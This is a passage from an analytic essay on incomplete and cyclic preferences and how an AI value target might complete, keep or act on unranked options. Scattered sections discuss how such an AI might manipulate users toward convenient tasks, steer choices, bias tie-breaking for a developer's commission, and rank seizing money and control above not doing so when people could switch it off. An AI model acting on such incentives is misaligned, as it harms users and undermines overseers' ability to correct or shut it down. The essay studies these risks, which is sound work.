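Lahiri's construction was only meant to prove that a completion exists, but it also selects a particular ranking for the job-seeker. Nothing is ranked above T+ or R, so both go in the top layer, and T goes in the second. This makes research equal to the better-paid teaching post. We could also prove the theorem by peeling off layers from the bottom. T and R would then go in the bottom layer, making research equal to the worse-paid post.

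HodgeRank, which fits scores to the strengths of a person's preferences, does something similar. Suppose the job-seeker prefers T+ to T by 1 unit. The method looks for scores that minimise

(t₊ − t − 1)²,

where t₊ and t are the scores of the two teaching posts. The score for research, r, does not appear in the formula. The fit is perfect with t₊ = ½ and t = −½ whether r is 0, 10 or −10.

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) gets a single answer by choosing the solution whose squared scores have the smallest sum. This sets r to 0 and puts research exactly between the two teaching posts. The paper adds that every solution gives the same order of options, but this is true only if comparisons link all the options, directly or through others. *An Application of HodgeRank to Online Peer Assessment* (2018) states that condition explicitly, and the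 job-seeker's preferences don't meet it. If a person has ranked none of the options, choosing the smallest sum gives every option a score of 0, so HodgeRank ties them all.

Linking teaching and research through a third job does not solve the problem. Suppose the job-seeker also prefers T+ to their present office job by 3 units and R to the office job by 2. The scores now fit perfectly, with R level with T and 1 unit below T+. That inference might be reasonable if the job-seeker had never compared teaching with research, but they have, and they found no ranking. HodgeRank gives a missing comparison a weight of zero, whether the job-seeker considered the options and couldn't rank them or was never asked.

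The method suits the data for which Jiang and colleagues designed it. More than 99% of the possible ratings in their Netflix data are missing, because most customers have rated only a very small fraction of the films. Once they pool all customers, fewer than 0.22% of the pairs of films lack a comparison. These are gaps in the records, so a good guess at what a viewer would think of an unseen film is useful. A gap that remains after careful comparison is different. A designer who wants to preserve it has to record it separately and check which options the comparisons link.

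### Repair first, then complete

When preferences are both incomplete and incoherent, the order of operations can change the result. Lahiri's first step adds every ranking that follows by transitivity, which is harmless if there are no cycles. But in the house-hunter's cycle, F ≻ H ≻ C ≻ F, the chain from the house through the cottage to the flat adds H ≽ F, which turns "flat over house" into a tie. The other two preferences become ties in the same way, so all three homes are ranked equally.

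Aryal builds a theory of utility on this treatment of cycles with good reason, since any numbers that respect all the weak preferences in a cycle must be equal. But the treatment discards every strict preference among the options in the cycle, and in a long cycle that can be nearly everything the person said. The person in the earlier example prefers the lower-numbered of any two out of six homes, except that they prefer home 6 to home 1. Closing the resulting cycle, 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 ≻ 5 ≻ 6 ≻ 1, under transitivity ties all six homes, so one odd answer causes the 14 consistent ones to be discarded. Minimal editing reverses the odd answer and keeps the rest.

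Filling gaps before looking for cycles is risky too. Suppose someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has never compared X with Z, and a badly designed questionnaire records a coin toss as "Z over X". A rule that drops as few preferences as possible could break the resulting cycle equally well by dropping any of the three, two of which are real. The safest order is to repair the cycles, then add what follows by transitivity, and then consider the gaps that remain.

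### When does completion discover a value?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in preferences that can close in exactly one way, in several ways, or not at all. Filling a gap means something different for each kind.

If there is only one way to fill a gap in someone's ranking, they could find it through observation, introspection or logic. Completing the ranking is then a matter of discovery, and the result can be wrong. If there are several ways, whoever completes the ranking is making a decision. If there is no way to fill the gap, it is usually because the options differ in ways that the person can't compare on a common scale. The encyclopedia's examples are choosing between the deaths of two acquaintances and the death of a friend, or between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. If someone still can't rank these after all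 the reflection they are capable of, completing the ranking attributes to them a preference that they don't have and wouldn't come to have.

We can't use Szpilrajn's result to identify which kind of gap a person has, because it applies to all three. Even a gap that the person could never close can be filled consistently in either direction. The evidence has to come from the person. A designer might run several extrapolations that present the facts in different orders and frame the choice in different ways. If they all produce the same ranking, the gap was probably of the first kind. If they produce different rankings, it was probably of the second, and if they produce none, of the third. Agreement would be weak evidence, however, if all the extrapolations shared a bias.

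### Possible grounds for filling a gap

Further reflection is the best ground for filling in a missing ranking when it uncovers what the person's existing values imply. Cailloux and Destercke describe a clear example from methods for decisions with several criteria. Suppose a gardener scores vegetables on three criteria and prefers one with scores (0, 0, 2) to one with scores (0, 4, 0). If the gardener accepts that a criterion on which two vegetables score equally shouldn't affect the choice, they must also prefer (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), even if they have never compared that pair. The same principle and preference don't determine how (1, 1, 1) ranks against (0, 2, 2), so a method that draws only the conclusions common to every admissible model of the gardener's preferences will leave that pair unranked.

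Reflection can also change preferences. Cailloux and Destercke mention that Leonard Savage, whose theory assumes completeness, reported changing his own preferences on reflection. So a newly formed ranking should pass the same stability test they set for any preference.

**Meta-preferences** seem to let people fill the gaps in their own rankings. The job-seeker might say, "When I can't decide, give me the job that pays less, so that money doesn't sway me." Suppose T pays $50,000, R pays $51,000 and T+ pays $52,000. The rule puts T above R and R above T+. But the job-seeker already prefers T+ to T, so the rule turns consistent preferences into a cycle, T+ ≻ T ≻ R ≻ T+, even though it is sensible and applies only to gaps.

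We can avoid the cycle by filling one gap at a time and drawing the consequences before moving on. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) states that this is always possible, because a transitive ranking that does not already put Y at least as high as X has a completion with X strictly above Y. But the order in which we fill the gaps then determines which career ranks higher. If we apply the rule to R and T first, T goes above R, and so T+ must too. If we apply it to R and T+ first, R goes above both teaching posts. The job-seeker would need a further preference about the order, and probably doesn't have one.

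With this, every one of the five completions is the output of some reasonable-looking procedure.

| Completion | Procedure that produces it |
|---|---|
| R ≻ T+ ≻ T | the lower-pay rule, starting with R and T+ |
| R ~ T+ ≻ T | layers from the top |
| T+ ≻ R ≻ T | HodgeRank with the smallest scores |
| T+ ≻ T ~ R | layers from the bottom |
| T+ ≻ T ≻ R | the lower-pay rule, starting with R and T |

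**Averaging over completions** looks more neutral because it favors no completion. niplav suggests two ways to combine them. One is to treat each completion as a voter and use methods from social choice theory. Impossibility results such as Kenneth Arrow's still apply, but strategic voting is not a concern because completions are not agents that could manipulate the result. The other is to treat the completions as rival ethical theories and use philosophers' proposed methods for acting under moral uncertainty. These methods rely on the probability that each theory is correct, so they make most sense if one completion is correct and we don't know which, as with gaps of the first kind.

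For the job-seeker, the average places in the three completions without ties are 1⅓ for T+, 2 for R and 2⅔ for T, so research again ends up in the middle. But this order depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the school advertises two more teaching posts, both better paid than T+, and the job-seeker can't rank either against research. There are now five completions without ties, in which the average place is 3 for research and 3.6 for T+. Research now ranks above T+, although the job-seeker has learned nothing new about either.

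Requiring near-unanimity avoids creating cycles, but the result still depends on the list. *A Characterization of Consistent Collective Choice Rules* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2006) analyses rules that put X above Y when only a few voters disagree. With n options, such a rule never produces a cycle with a strict step if the dissenters always make up less than 1/n of the voters who don't rank the two level. In the job-seeker's case, one completion in three goes against the majority on each gap, which is exactly 1/n, so the rule leaves both gaps open. With ten posts in each career, however, only one of the 184,756 completions puts the worst research post above the best teaching post. The rule would therefore rank the best teaching post higher, even if the job-seeker had considered that pair and found no ranking. The count depends on the lengths of the two lists, and it is hard to see why that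 should matter to someone choosing a career.

**The person's own later choice** has an authority that these calculations lack. If a gap can be filled in several ways, it seems right for the person to decide which. If the job-seeker signs the research contract and comes to prefer research, extrapolation can add that ranking without inventing it. But people often choose without forming a preference, and the study of the polluted beach suggests that whoever frames a choice may largely determine it. An AI should not frame the question if it would find one answer more convenient. A choice also supports only the ranking it expresses and what follows from that ranking. Choosing R over T+ would place research above both teaching posts, but choosing R over T would leave R and T+ unranked.

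### The case for completing

The argument from exploitation is weak if an agent can avoid losses by remembering what it has turned down. A better argument concerns gambles. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) considers Negative Dominance, the principle that if someone prefers one gamble to another, they must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. It is hard to see why anyone would prefer a gamble that fails this test.

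Suppose the job-seeker judges jobs by how much they help pupils and how much they contribute to discovery, has no way to weigh one against the other, and prefers one job to another only if it is better on both.

| Option | Helping pupils | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| teaching | 3 | 0 |
| research | 0 | 3 |
| mixed post | 1 | 1 |
| coin toss between teaching and research, on average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

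They can't rank the mixed post against teaching or against research. Yet if they judge gambles by their averages, they prefer the coin toss between teaching and research to the mixed post, since its average is higher on both criteria. This violates Negative Dominance, because however the coin lands, they will get a job they don't prefer to the mixed post.

Filling in the missing rankings removes the problem. If the job-seeker gives pupils a weight of w and discovery a weight of 1 − w, teaching scores 3w, research scores 3(1 − w) and the mixed post scores 1. Either teaching or research must score at least 1.5, so the job-seeker prefers at least one possible result of the toss to the mixed post. Lederman proves that when the range of options is rich enough, incomplete preferences can't satisfy Negative Dominance, Independence (the expected-utility axiom about mixing gambles) and several other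 plausible principles all at once.

A defender of gaps could accept the coin toss as a sensible hedge, or reject Independence. Either reply gives up something that looked like a basic requirement of rational choice. So gaps are a real theoretical drawback in a target that has to guide decisions under uncertainty.

One missing ranking can also lead to others. If someone can't rank the loss of the pyramids against the loss of the panda, they may also be unable to rank many pairs of whole futures where one loses the pyramids and the other loses the panda, even if one future is somewhat better in other ways. If an AI's target covers whole futures, most of the pairs it has to compare might be unranked. A designer who fills the gaps with a published rule at least lets people inspect and dispute it, which is better than letting an algorithm fill them unnoticed.

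These are reasons to have some completion, but they support all five of the job-seeker's completions equally, so a designer who accepts them still has to pick one.

### The case against completing

Picking one complete ranking commits the person to claims they would reject. Suppose the job-seeker prefers research if teaching pays less than $40,000, prefers teaching if it pays more than $90,000, and has no ranking in between. Any complete ranking in which more pay always makes teaching better has to switch from research to teaching at some exact salary in that range. If it switches at $41,000, the AI will treat teaching at $42,000 as better than research, although the job-seeker has spent months unable to rank the two.

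The mistake may affect what the AI does. An AI that ranks teaching higher has a reason to steer the job-seeker towards teaching, and to count it as a loss if they freely choose research. If the target had kept the gap, the AI would have had no reason to favour either career. Completion overrules the job-seeker's considered judgement that there is no ranking to make, even though it overrules no ranking they have made. It may do so in the choices that people most want to make for themselves.

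Many gaps don't need filling. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone choosing among five objects who knows they prefer A to each of the others. Those four rankings are enough to make the choice, so the other six pairs can stay unranked. If A becomes unavailable, the AI can ask about the rest then, when the person may know more.

Completing a ranking early is also hard to undo. Someone who receives only the finished ranking T+ ≻ R ≻ T can't tell that the job-seeker supplied "T+ over T" and an algorithm supplied the rest. Aryal makes the related point that representing incomplete preferences with one utility function either loses information or forces an arbitrary aggregation. A designer who leaves the gap can fill it later, once the person has reflected further or made a choice.

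Preserving the gaps need not take much storage. The job-seeker's preferences are exactly those shared by two completions, the one with research at the top and the one with research at the bottom. Dushnik and Miller show that other preferences can require more rankings, with no upper limit on how many, but a finite set of rankings can always reproduce every preference and gap in a finite list of options.

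## Can an AI system act on a target that leaves some options unranked?

Two complete rankings are enough to record the job-seeker's preferences and gaps, but an AI can't act on rankings alone. It rarely knows exactly what its actions will lead to, and a ranking doesn't show whether a 60% chance of the research post is worth more than a guaranteed teaching post. A utility function does, because the AI can average the function's scores over the possible outcomes. For a target with gaps, the AI needs several utility functions.

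### Using a set of utility functions

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann studied people whose preferences over gambles meet the usual axioms except completeness. He showed that a single utility function can give X a higher score than Y whenever such a person prefers X to Y. But X may also score higher when the person has no ranking between the two, so the scores alone don't show what the person prefers. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem by using a set of functions. Under their conditions, the person ranks one gamble at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an average score. If some functions give the first gamble a higher average score and others give the second a higher one, the person has no ranking between them.

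Suppose two functions represent the job-seeker's preferences. Function u gives more weight to teaching, and function v to research. The table adds a mixed post (M) that combines teaching and research.

| Option | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| T, the original teaching post | 6 | 2 |
| T+, the better-paid teaching post | 7 | 3 |
| R, the research post | 2 | 7 |
| M, the mixed post | 4 | 4 |

T+ scores higher than T on both functions, so it ranks higher. R scores lower than either teaching post on u and higher on v, so it is unranked against both. If each further raise of the same size adds 1 point on both functions, the teaching post ranks above research only after five raises in total. Adding u and v would give a single function of the kind Aumann described, with 8 for T, 9 for R and 10 for T+. This function keeps the preference for T+ over T, but it also ranks research between the two teaching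 posts, although the job-seeker ranked it against neither.

An AI would have to learn such functions from the person. Benavoli and colleagues tried this with a simulated chooser who had two hidden utility functions and could keep more than one option from each list. From 100 choices among 60 options, their method recovered both functions, apart from differences that would not affect any choice.

Wang suggests building an AI from many reward models that weight the person's objectives slightly differently. If the models pick different options, the AI treats the choice as hard. The proposal is only conceptual, and Wang expects such an AI to be slower and more expensive than one with a single model. A designer would also have to decide how much the weights should vary. The shopper ranks three apples and four oranges exactly level with one apple and seven oranges, but even a slight difference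 in how the models trade apples for oranges would make the AI treat that tie as a hard choice. If the weights varied too little, however, the AI would rank posts that the job-seeker can't.

### Four rules for choosing

The functions show which options rank above others, but the AI also needs a rule for choosing when several remain.

| Rule | What it recommends |
|---|---|
| Choose any option that nothing else beats | T+, R or M |
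| Choose an option that is best on some function | T+ or R |
| Be cautious: choose the option whose lowest score is highest | M |
| Hand the unbeaten options to the person | whichever of T+, R and M they pick |

Every rule excludes T, but the cautious rule picks the mixed post, which the best-on-some-function rule forbids.

Choosing any unbeaten option can lead to losses over a series of choices, as in the Single-Souring pump. Bales, Cohen and Handfield add in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that these losses can repeat. After trading T+ for R and then R for T, an AI would pay ten cents to upgrade T to T+ and could then start again. Thornley's policy of refusing anything worse than an option already turned down would prevent this.

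Even for a single choice, an option can be unbeaten only because the list leaves out a better one. A coin toss between T+ and R averages 4.5 on u and 5 on v, which beats the mixed post, M, as in the earlier example of a coin toss between teaching and research. So if the AI can toss a coin, it should no longer choose M.

Choosing an option that is best on some function has a subtler problem, which is that adding averages of u and v to the set can change which options the rule permits without changing the ranking. The ranking stays the same because whenever u and v agree on how two options compare, their averages agree too. Suppose the mixed post improves to 5 on both functions but is still not the best on either. On an average that gives u a weight of 45%, it scores 5, while T+ scores 4.8 and R scores 4.75. The rule therefore permits the mixed post if the set includes that average, but not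 if it contains only u and v. Designers can avoid this problem by always including every average.

Both rules also permit reckless choices. A remote teaching post might score 8 on u but −100 on v, because it would end any chance of doing research. Both rules would allow it, since no other option beats it and it is the best option on u.

The cautious rule rejects the remote post, but it has to compare scores on two functions that have no common zero. Adding 10 to every score on v changes no preference, yet each option's lowest score is then its score on u, so the rule chooses T+. Adding 10 to every score on u instead makes it choose R. Rescaling each function so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1 makes the rule choose M again. But if we then add a terrible job that scores −18 on u and 2 on v, rescaling makes the rule choose R, although nobody would take the terrible job.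 A cautious rule based on possible outcomes may instead permit everything because, as Bales and colleagues point out, the worst thing that could happen is often possible whatever one does.

With enough functions, the unbeaten rule also excludes almost nothing. Suppose ten functions rank 100 options in unrelated ways. The chance that one given option beats another on all ten is 1 in 1,024, so on average at least 90 of the 100 options are unbeaten. Rankings based on real values would agree more than this. But an AI whose target covers whole futures might need many functions, and the rule would then permit it to do nearly anything.

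Handing the choice to the person works best when decisions are rare and there is time to think. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in which researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating organs. They discarded each rule that did worse than another on some measures and better on none, then left policymakers to choose among the rest by weighing deaths against regional fairness. A self-driving car can't do this, because it chooses a path at every moment and handing each hard choice to the driver would be dangerous. Handing over the choice also doesn't help much if 90 options are left.

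Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, lists other possibilities, including doing nothing, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better option and researching the question further, but considers none ideal. Eckersley finds probabilities easier to act on. The AI could take the option most likely to be best if its lead is large enough, and otherwise ask. This requires a probability for each ranking, which makes sense if one ranking is correct and nobody knows which. But there may be no correct ranking of the options the job-seeker leaves unranked.

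### Two prizes in two boxes

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, raised a problem on which these approaches differ even when there is only one choice to make. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets the teaching contract T and which gets the research contract R, then puts a dollar in the right-hand box. The job-seeker sees the dollar but not the contracts, and may take one box.

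| | T is in the right box | R is in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | T and a dollar | R and a dollar |
| Take the left box | R | T |

Hare says decision theory divides over whether they must take the right box, and he works out a theory for each answer.

One answer is that they may take either box. If they could look inside, they would have no preference between the boxes, whichever way the coin had landed. This is because a dollar doesn't settle the choice between T and R. They already know this, so it seems reasonable to defer to their better-informed self. Hare calls this theory *deferentialism*.

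The other answer is that the player must take the right box, because they know of one consideration in its favour, the dollar, and none in favour of the left. Hare also compares this with a one-box game, where a coin decides whether the box contains T or R, and the player can take it with or without a dollar. Refusing the dollar would be silly. In both games, the player chooses between a half chance of each contract with a dollar and a half chance of each without it. If only the possible outcomes and their probabilities matter, the player must take the right box in the two-box game too.

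Hare leans towards this answer and calls the theory *prospectism*. It permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility on some completion of the person's preferences. This is the best-on-some-function rule, applied to gambles. If a dollar adds 0.1 to both scores, the right box averages 4.1 on u and 4.6 on v, and the left box averages 4 and 4.5. The right box scores higher on every function, so any AI that averages a set of utility functions will choose it, as prospectism requires.

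Bales and colleagues reject prospectism because it conflicts with *Competitiveness*. Under this principle, an action is permissible if, in every possible state of the world, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. The principle applies only when the action doesn't affect how likely each state is. Taking the left box is permissible under Competitiveness because R is no worse than T with a dollar, and T is no worse than R with a dollar.

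They also answer both of Hare's arguments. Against the appeal to considerations, they imagine a charity offering someone a choice of two boxes, one with a voucher for a suit shop and the other with a voucher for a casual clothes shop. A coin flip decides which voucher goes in which box, and the right box also gets a dollar. If the coin lands heads, the left box gets the casual voucher and both boxes also get a suit. The person values having a suit and the casual voucher together far more than any other outcome. Apart from the dollar, each item is as likely to be in one box as in the other, so counting the items separately favors the right box. But the person should take the left box, so we can't always count considerations one by one. The example doesn't refute prospectism, which compares whole outcomes and would also recommend the left box.

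Their reply to the single-box comparison uses a die, where a six puts T in the right box and any other number puts R there. Prospectism then permits either box, though in the single-box game the player should still take the dollar. With the scores used here, prospectism requires the right box only if the chance that it contains T is between 48.75% and 51%. This narrow range makes sense because outside it, one box is noticeably more likely to contain teaching and the other research, and a dollar is too small to settle that choice.

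Bales and colleagues also find a stronger principle plausible, which says that if any action passes the test, one must choose an action that passes. Suppose one box certainly contains T+, and the other contains T or R with equal chances. T+ is never worse than what is in the other box and may be better, so the principle requires choosing it. But T+ scores 7 on u and 3 on v, while the gamble averages 4 on u and 4.5 on v, so a set of functions leaves the two unranked. The principle does not count the chance of research as a benefit, so it is open to the same objection as Gustafsson's argument for precaution.

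The argument that one may take the left box has some force for a person choosing once, but it is weaker for an AI that makes many such choices. Over 100 independent games, always taking the left box yields about as many contracts of each kind as always taking the right, but $100 less. A review of Hare's later book, *The Limits of Kindness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses a rescuer who can save one person in 3 hours or a different person in 2.5, but doesn't know who is where. Deferentialism permits the slower rescue. A rescue service that regularly chose it would save just as many people, but each would wait an extra half hour. This favours averaging the functions, at least for a system that serves many people.

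### Arguments for keeping the gaps

Alignment researchers have mostly used a single utility function. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 87% relied on utility maximisation and 82% used preferences as a proxy for values. The review found these papers by following citations to four influential ones, at least three of which are about training AI on human preferences or feedback. The sample therefore probably overstates how common these practices are in the field.

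#### Conflicting principles

Eckersley made an early case for leaving some options unranked, based on a problem in population ethics studied by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The problem starts with a very happy population. Making everyone in it happier and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living seems no worse. Giving everyone in this larger population the same low level of welfare, slightly above that of the added people, seems at least as good, because it is more equal. Raising everyone's welfare a little is clearly better. But the result is a huge population with lives barely worth living, and many people would rank the original population at least as high. These judgements form a cycle in which one step is strictly better than the last.

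Eckersley argues that, without agreement on which principle to give up, building one choice into systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives would be irresponsible. Leaving some comparisons open avoids claiming a certainty nobody has. But the AI must still act, and whatever it does will fit some principles better than others. So the argument gives a good reason for the AI to report the conflict and ask for help, but a weaker reason to think it will act better when it must decide alone.

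Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. But people who can switch an AI off may threaten nearly all of its objectives. If more money and control would raise an AI's score on every one of its objective functions, it would rank seizing them above not doing so, whether it had one function or a thousand.

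#### Faithfulness and locality

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for keeping gaps in people's rankings. The first is faithfulness, the same worry about steering people that counts against completing their rankings. That worry assumes the AI has no strong objection to steering people. A complete utility function could give great weight to people making their own choices, though its designer would have to decide how much. A gap removes a consistent reason to push everyone in the same direction, but it doesn't rule out steering, since an AI that may choose any unbeaten option may also choose for the person.

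Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' other argument is about safety. Suppose an assistant earns 10 points for completing an easy task and 4 for a hard one. If it maximises its total, it has a reason to persuade its user to ask for easy tasks. They propose giving it complete preferences among outcomes with the same schedule of tasks, but leaving outcomes with different schedules unranked against each other. The assistant would still try to do each task well, but it would have no preference about which task the user set.

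A gap would remove the assistant's reason to manipulate the user without giving the assistant a reason to refrain. An AI that takes any unbeaten option might still persuade the user as a side effect of some other plan. Wentworth raised the same problem about an AI with no preference about its off switch. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that AI tools with a limited scope may be safe without deliberately built gaps, and that nobody yet knows how to build such gaps into large systems. They ultimately want AI to follow norms suited to its social role instead of anyone's preferences. Wang replies that these norms can also conflict and leave options unranked.

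#### Hard choices

Wang describes several ways in which an AI that can't recognise hard choices may be misaligned. Values often can't be weighed against each other exactly. Even if all experts agreed about ethics with complete certainty, they might accept several weightings of efficiency and fairness, so a designer who gives the AI only one misrepresents their view. Wang grants that this doesn't apply to a few theories, such as pure utilitarianism. But if several weightings are acceptable, using one of them need not lead to a bad decision. The harm comes when people mistake it for the only correct weighting or can't change it.

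Wang also argues that we would find Sartre's student hard to trust if he chose between his mother and the Free French without difficulty, and that an AI that never finds a choice hard may seem untrustworthy for the same reason. This argument is about people's confidence in AI, which an AI could win just by learning to describe choices as hard. Wang acknowledges that people have long relied on ordinary computer programs that can't recognise hard choices either, but AI agents do a wider range of work with less supervision.

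Wang's third concern is that choices don't reveal whether a person had a preference, which the experiments on forced choice support.

#### Deferring to people

Benavoli and colleagues make the most formal argument. They model an AI that can carry out a proposal, do nothing, or let the person decide. Suppose the AI thinks the proposal is equally likely to be 4 points better than the status quo or 6 points worse. Carrying it out loses 1 point on average, and doing nothing gains 0. A rational person would accept the proposal only if it was better, so deferring gains 2 points on average, and the AI's uncertainty gives it a reason to defer.

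This reason weakens if the person's choices look unreliable, as they do when the person has to choose between options they can't rank. Benavoli and colleagues therefore let people report when they can't rank options, and give the AI several utility functions. They prove that if the person is rational, deferring is then never worse than the alternatives. They call this essentially equivalent to their result for a single utility function, but the single-function result is stronger when the AI is uncertain, because it makes deferring always optimal.

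The job-seeker's scores show the difference. Suppose the job-seeker has T, the AI proposes R, and it knows both functions. Benavoli and colleagues assume that people keep the status quo unless the proposal is better, so deferring leads to T, which scores 6 and 2. Acting leads to R, which scores 2 and 7. Neither choice is worse than the other, and Benavoli and colleagues say that the AI takes no action in such cases. The safety therefore comes from this extra rule for unranked options, rather than from the gap in the ranking alone.

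Their solution to the shutdown problem gives the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so no amount of success at other tasks can outweigh it. This solution doesn't use gaps either. They make a good case for letting people report gaps, but they don't show that an AI with gaps will defer.

### Defaults and the power to break ties

An AI that does nothing whenever it can't rank the best options may leave the person with something worse than all of them. Suppose the job-seeker's current office job scores 1 on both functions. T+ and R both beat it, but an AI that waits because it can't rank T+ and R will let both offers expire. A safer rule would count doing nothing as an option and exclude it when another option beats it.

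The outcome can also depend on the AI's default. If the AI keeps what the job-seeker has unless something else is better, someone who starts with T+ stays in teaching and someone who starts with R stays in research, even if their preferences are identical. If it accepts any new offer that isn't worse, the job-seeker ends up with the last one, so offers of T+, R and M in that order lead to the mixed post, and the reverse order leads to teaching. Thornley's policy doesn't help here, because none of the three is worse than another.

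So whoever sets the default or the order of the offers has power over the outcome. Suppose the school pays the AI's developer a commission, and the AI recommends T+ to everyone who can't rank teaching against research. Each recommendation is consistent with the user's preferences, so an auditor would have to compare recommendations across many users to notice the pattern. The same applies to an AI that finds 90 unbeaten options and shows the person three.

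Choosing at random would prevent this kind of bias. Wang thinks it is suitable for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but often not for choices as serious as the one Sartre's student faced. Wang also notes that it partly releases the agent from responsibility for the result. The AI could instead resolve the choice by changing its own objectives, much as people sometimes do when they deliberate. Wang knows of no technology that lets an AI do this as people do. Letting an AI change its objectives would also make its goals harder to track, and might leave it to make decisions about values that people should make themselves.

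A designer who leaves some options unranked therefore has to specify who breaks ties and how. Publishing the rule and recording each use of it would at least let people check for bias. A designer who uses a single utility function also has this power, but it is easier to overlook because they make these decisions in advance when they choose the weights.

### Could an AI keep a contradiction in the same way?

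The house-hunter prefers the flat to the house, the house to the cottage, and the cottage to the flat. No set of utility functions can represent these preferences because, as with the traveller's extrapolations, requiring agreement can leave some options unranked but can never produce a cycle.

An AI could store the three preferences as a list instead, but the usual choice rules would then fail. Every home loses to one of the others, so the unbeaten rule permits none of them. The best-on-some-function rule and the cautious rule need scores, which the cycle doesn't have. Eckersley quotes a suggestion by Arrhenius that moral theory may give no guidance on cycles with no unbeaten option. But doing nothing is also a choice, and if it leaves the house-hunter sleeping in a car, the AI could bring about the result they like least.

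The AI doesn't need to resolve the cycle when a better option is available. If the house-hunter prefers a villa to all three homes, the AI can choose the villa. If the villa is unavailable, the rule that Thoma borrows from voting theory excludes the car and permits the flat, the house and the cottage. But it treats the three homes much as it would if the house-hunter had no ranking of them.

Handing over the choice can also work if, as Levy suggests, the house-hunter is content with one home when all three are available. The three original preferences would still be inconsistent, though.

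As with the money pumps, the main difference between a gap and a cycle is that a cycle forces the AI to overrule a preference. Choosing research goes against none of the job-seeker's preferences. But if the AI keeps the house-hunter's cycle, choosing any of the three homes goes against one of the house-hunter's preferences, and which one depends on the home it picks.

A designer could remove the cycle by leaving some pairs of options unranked, but Eckersley proves that at least two of the cycle's steps must become unranked. If we leave only the cottage and the flat unranked against each other, the other two preferences still put the flat above the house and the house above the cottage, so by transitivity the flat ranks above the cottage. If we also leave the house and the cottage unranked against each other, only the preference for the flat over the house remains. Two utility functions can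 together represent this, one with the order flat, house, cottage and the other with the order cottage, flat, house.

Eckersley proves a similar limit for probabilities. If an AI assigns probabilities to several complete rankings, at least one preference in a cycle of n preferences must have a probability of at least 1/n of being wrong. The traveller with three equally likely rankings of New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles is exactly at this limit, since each original preference is wrong in one of the three.
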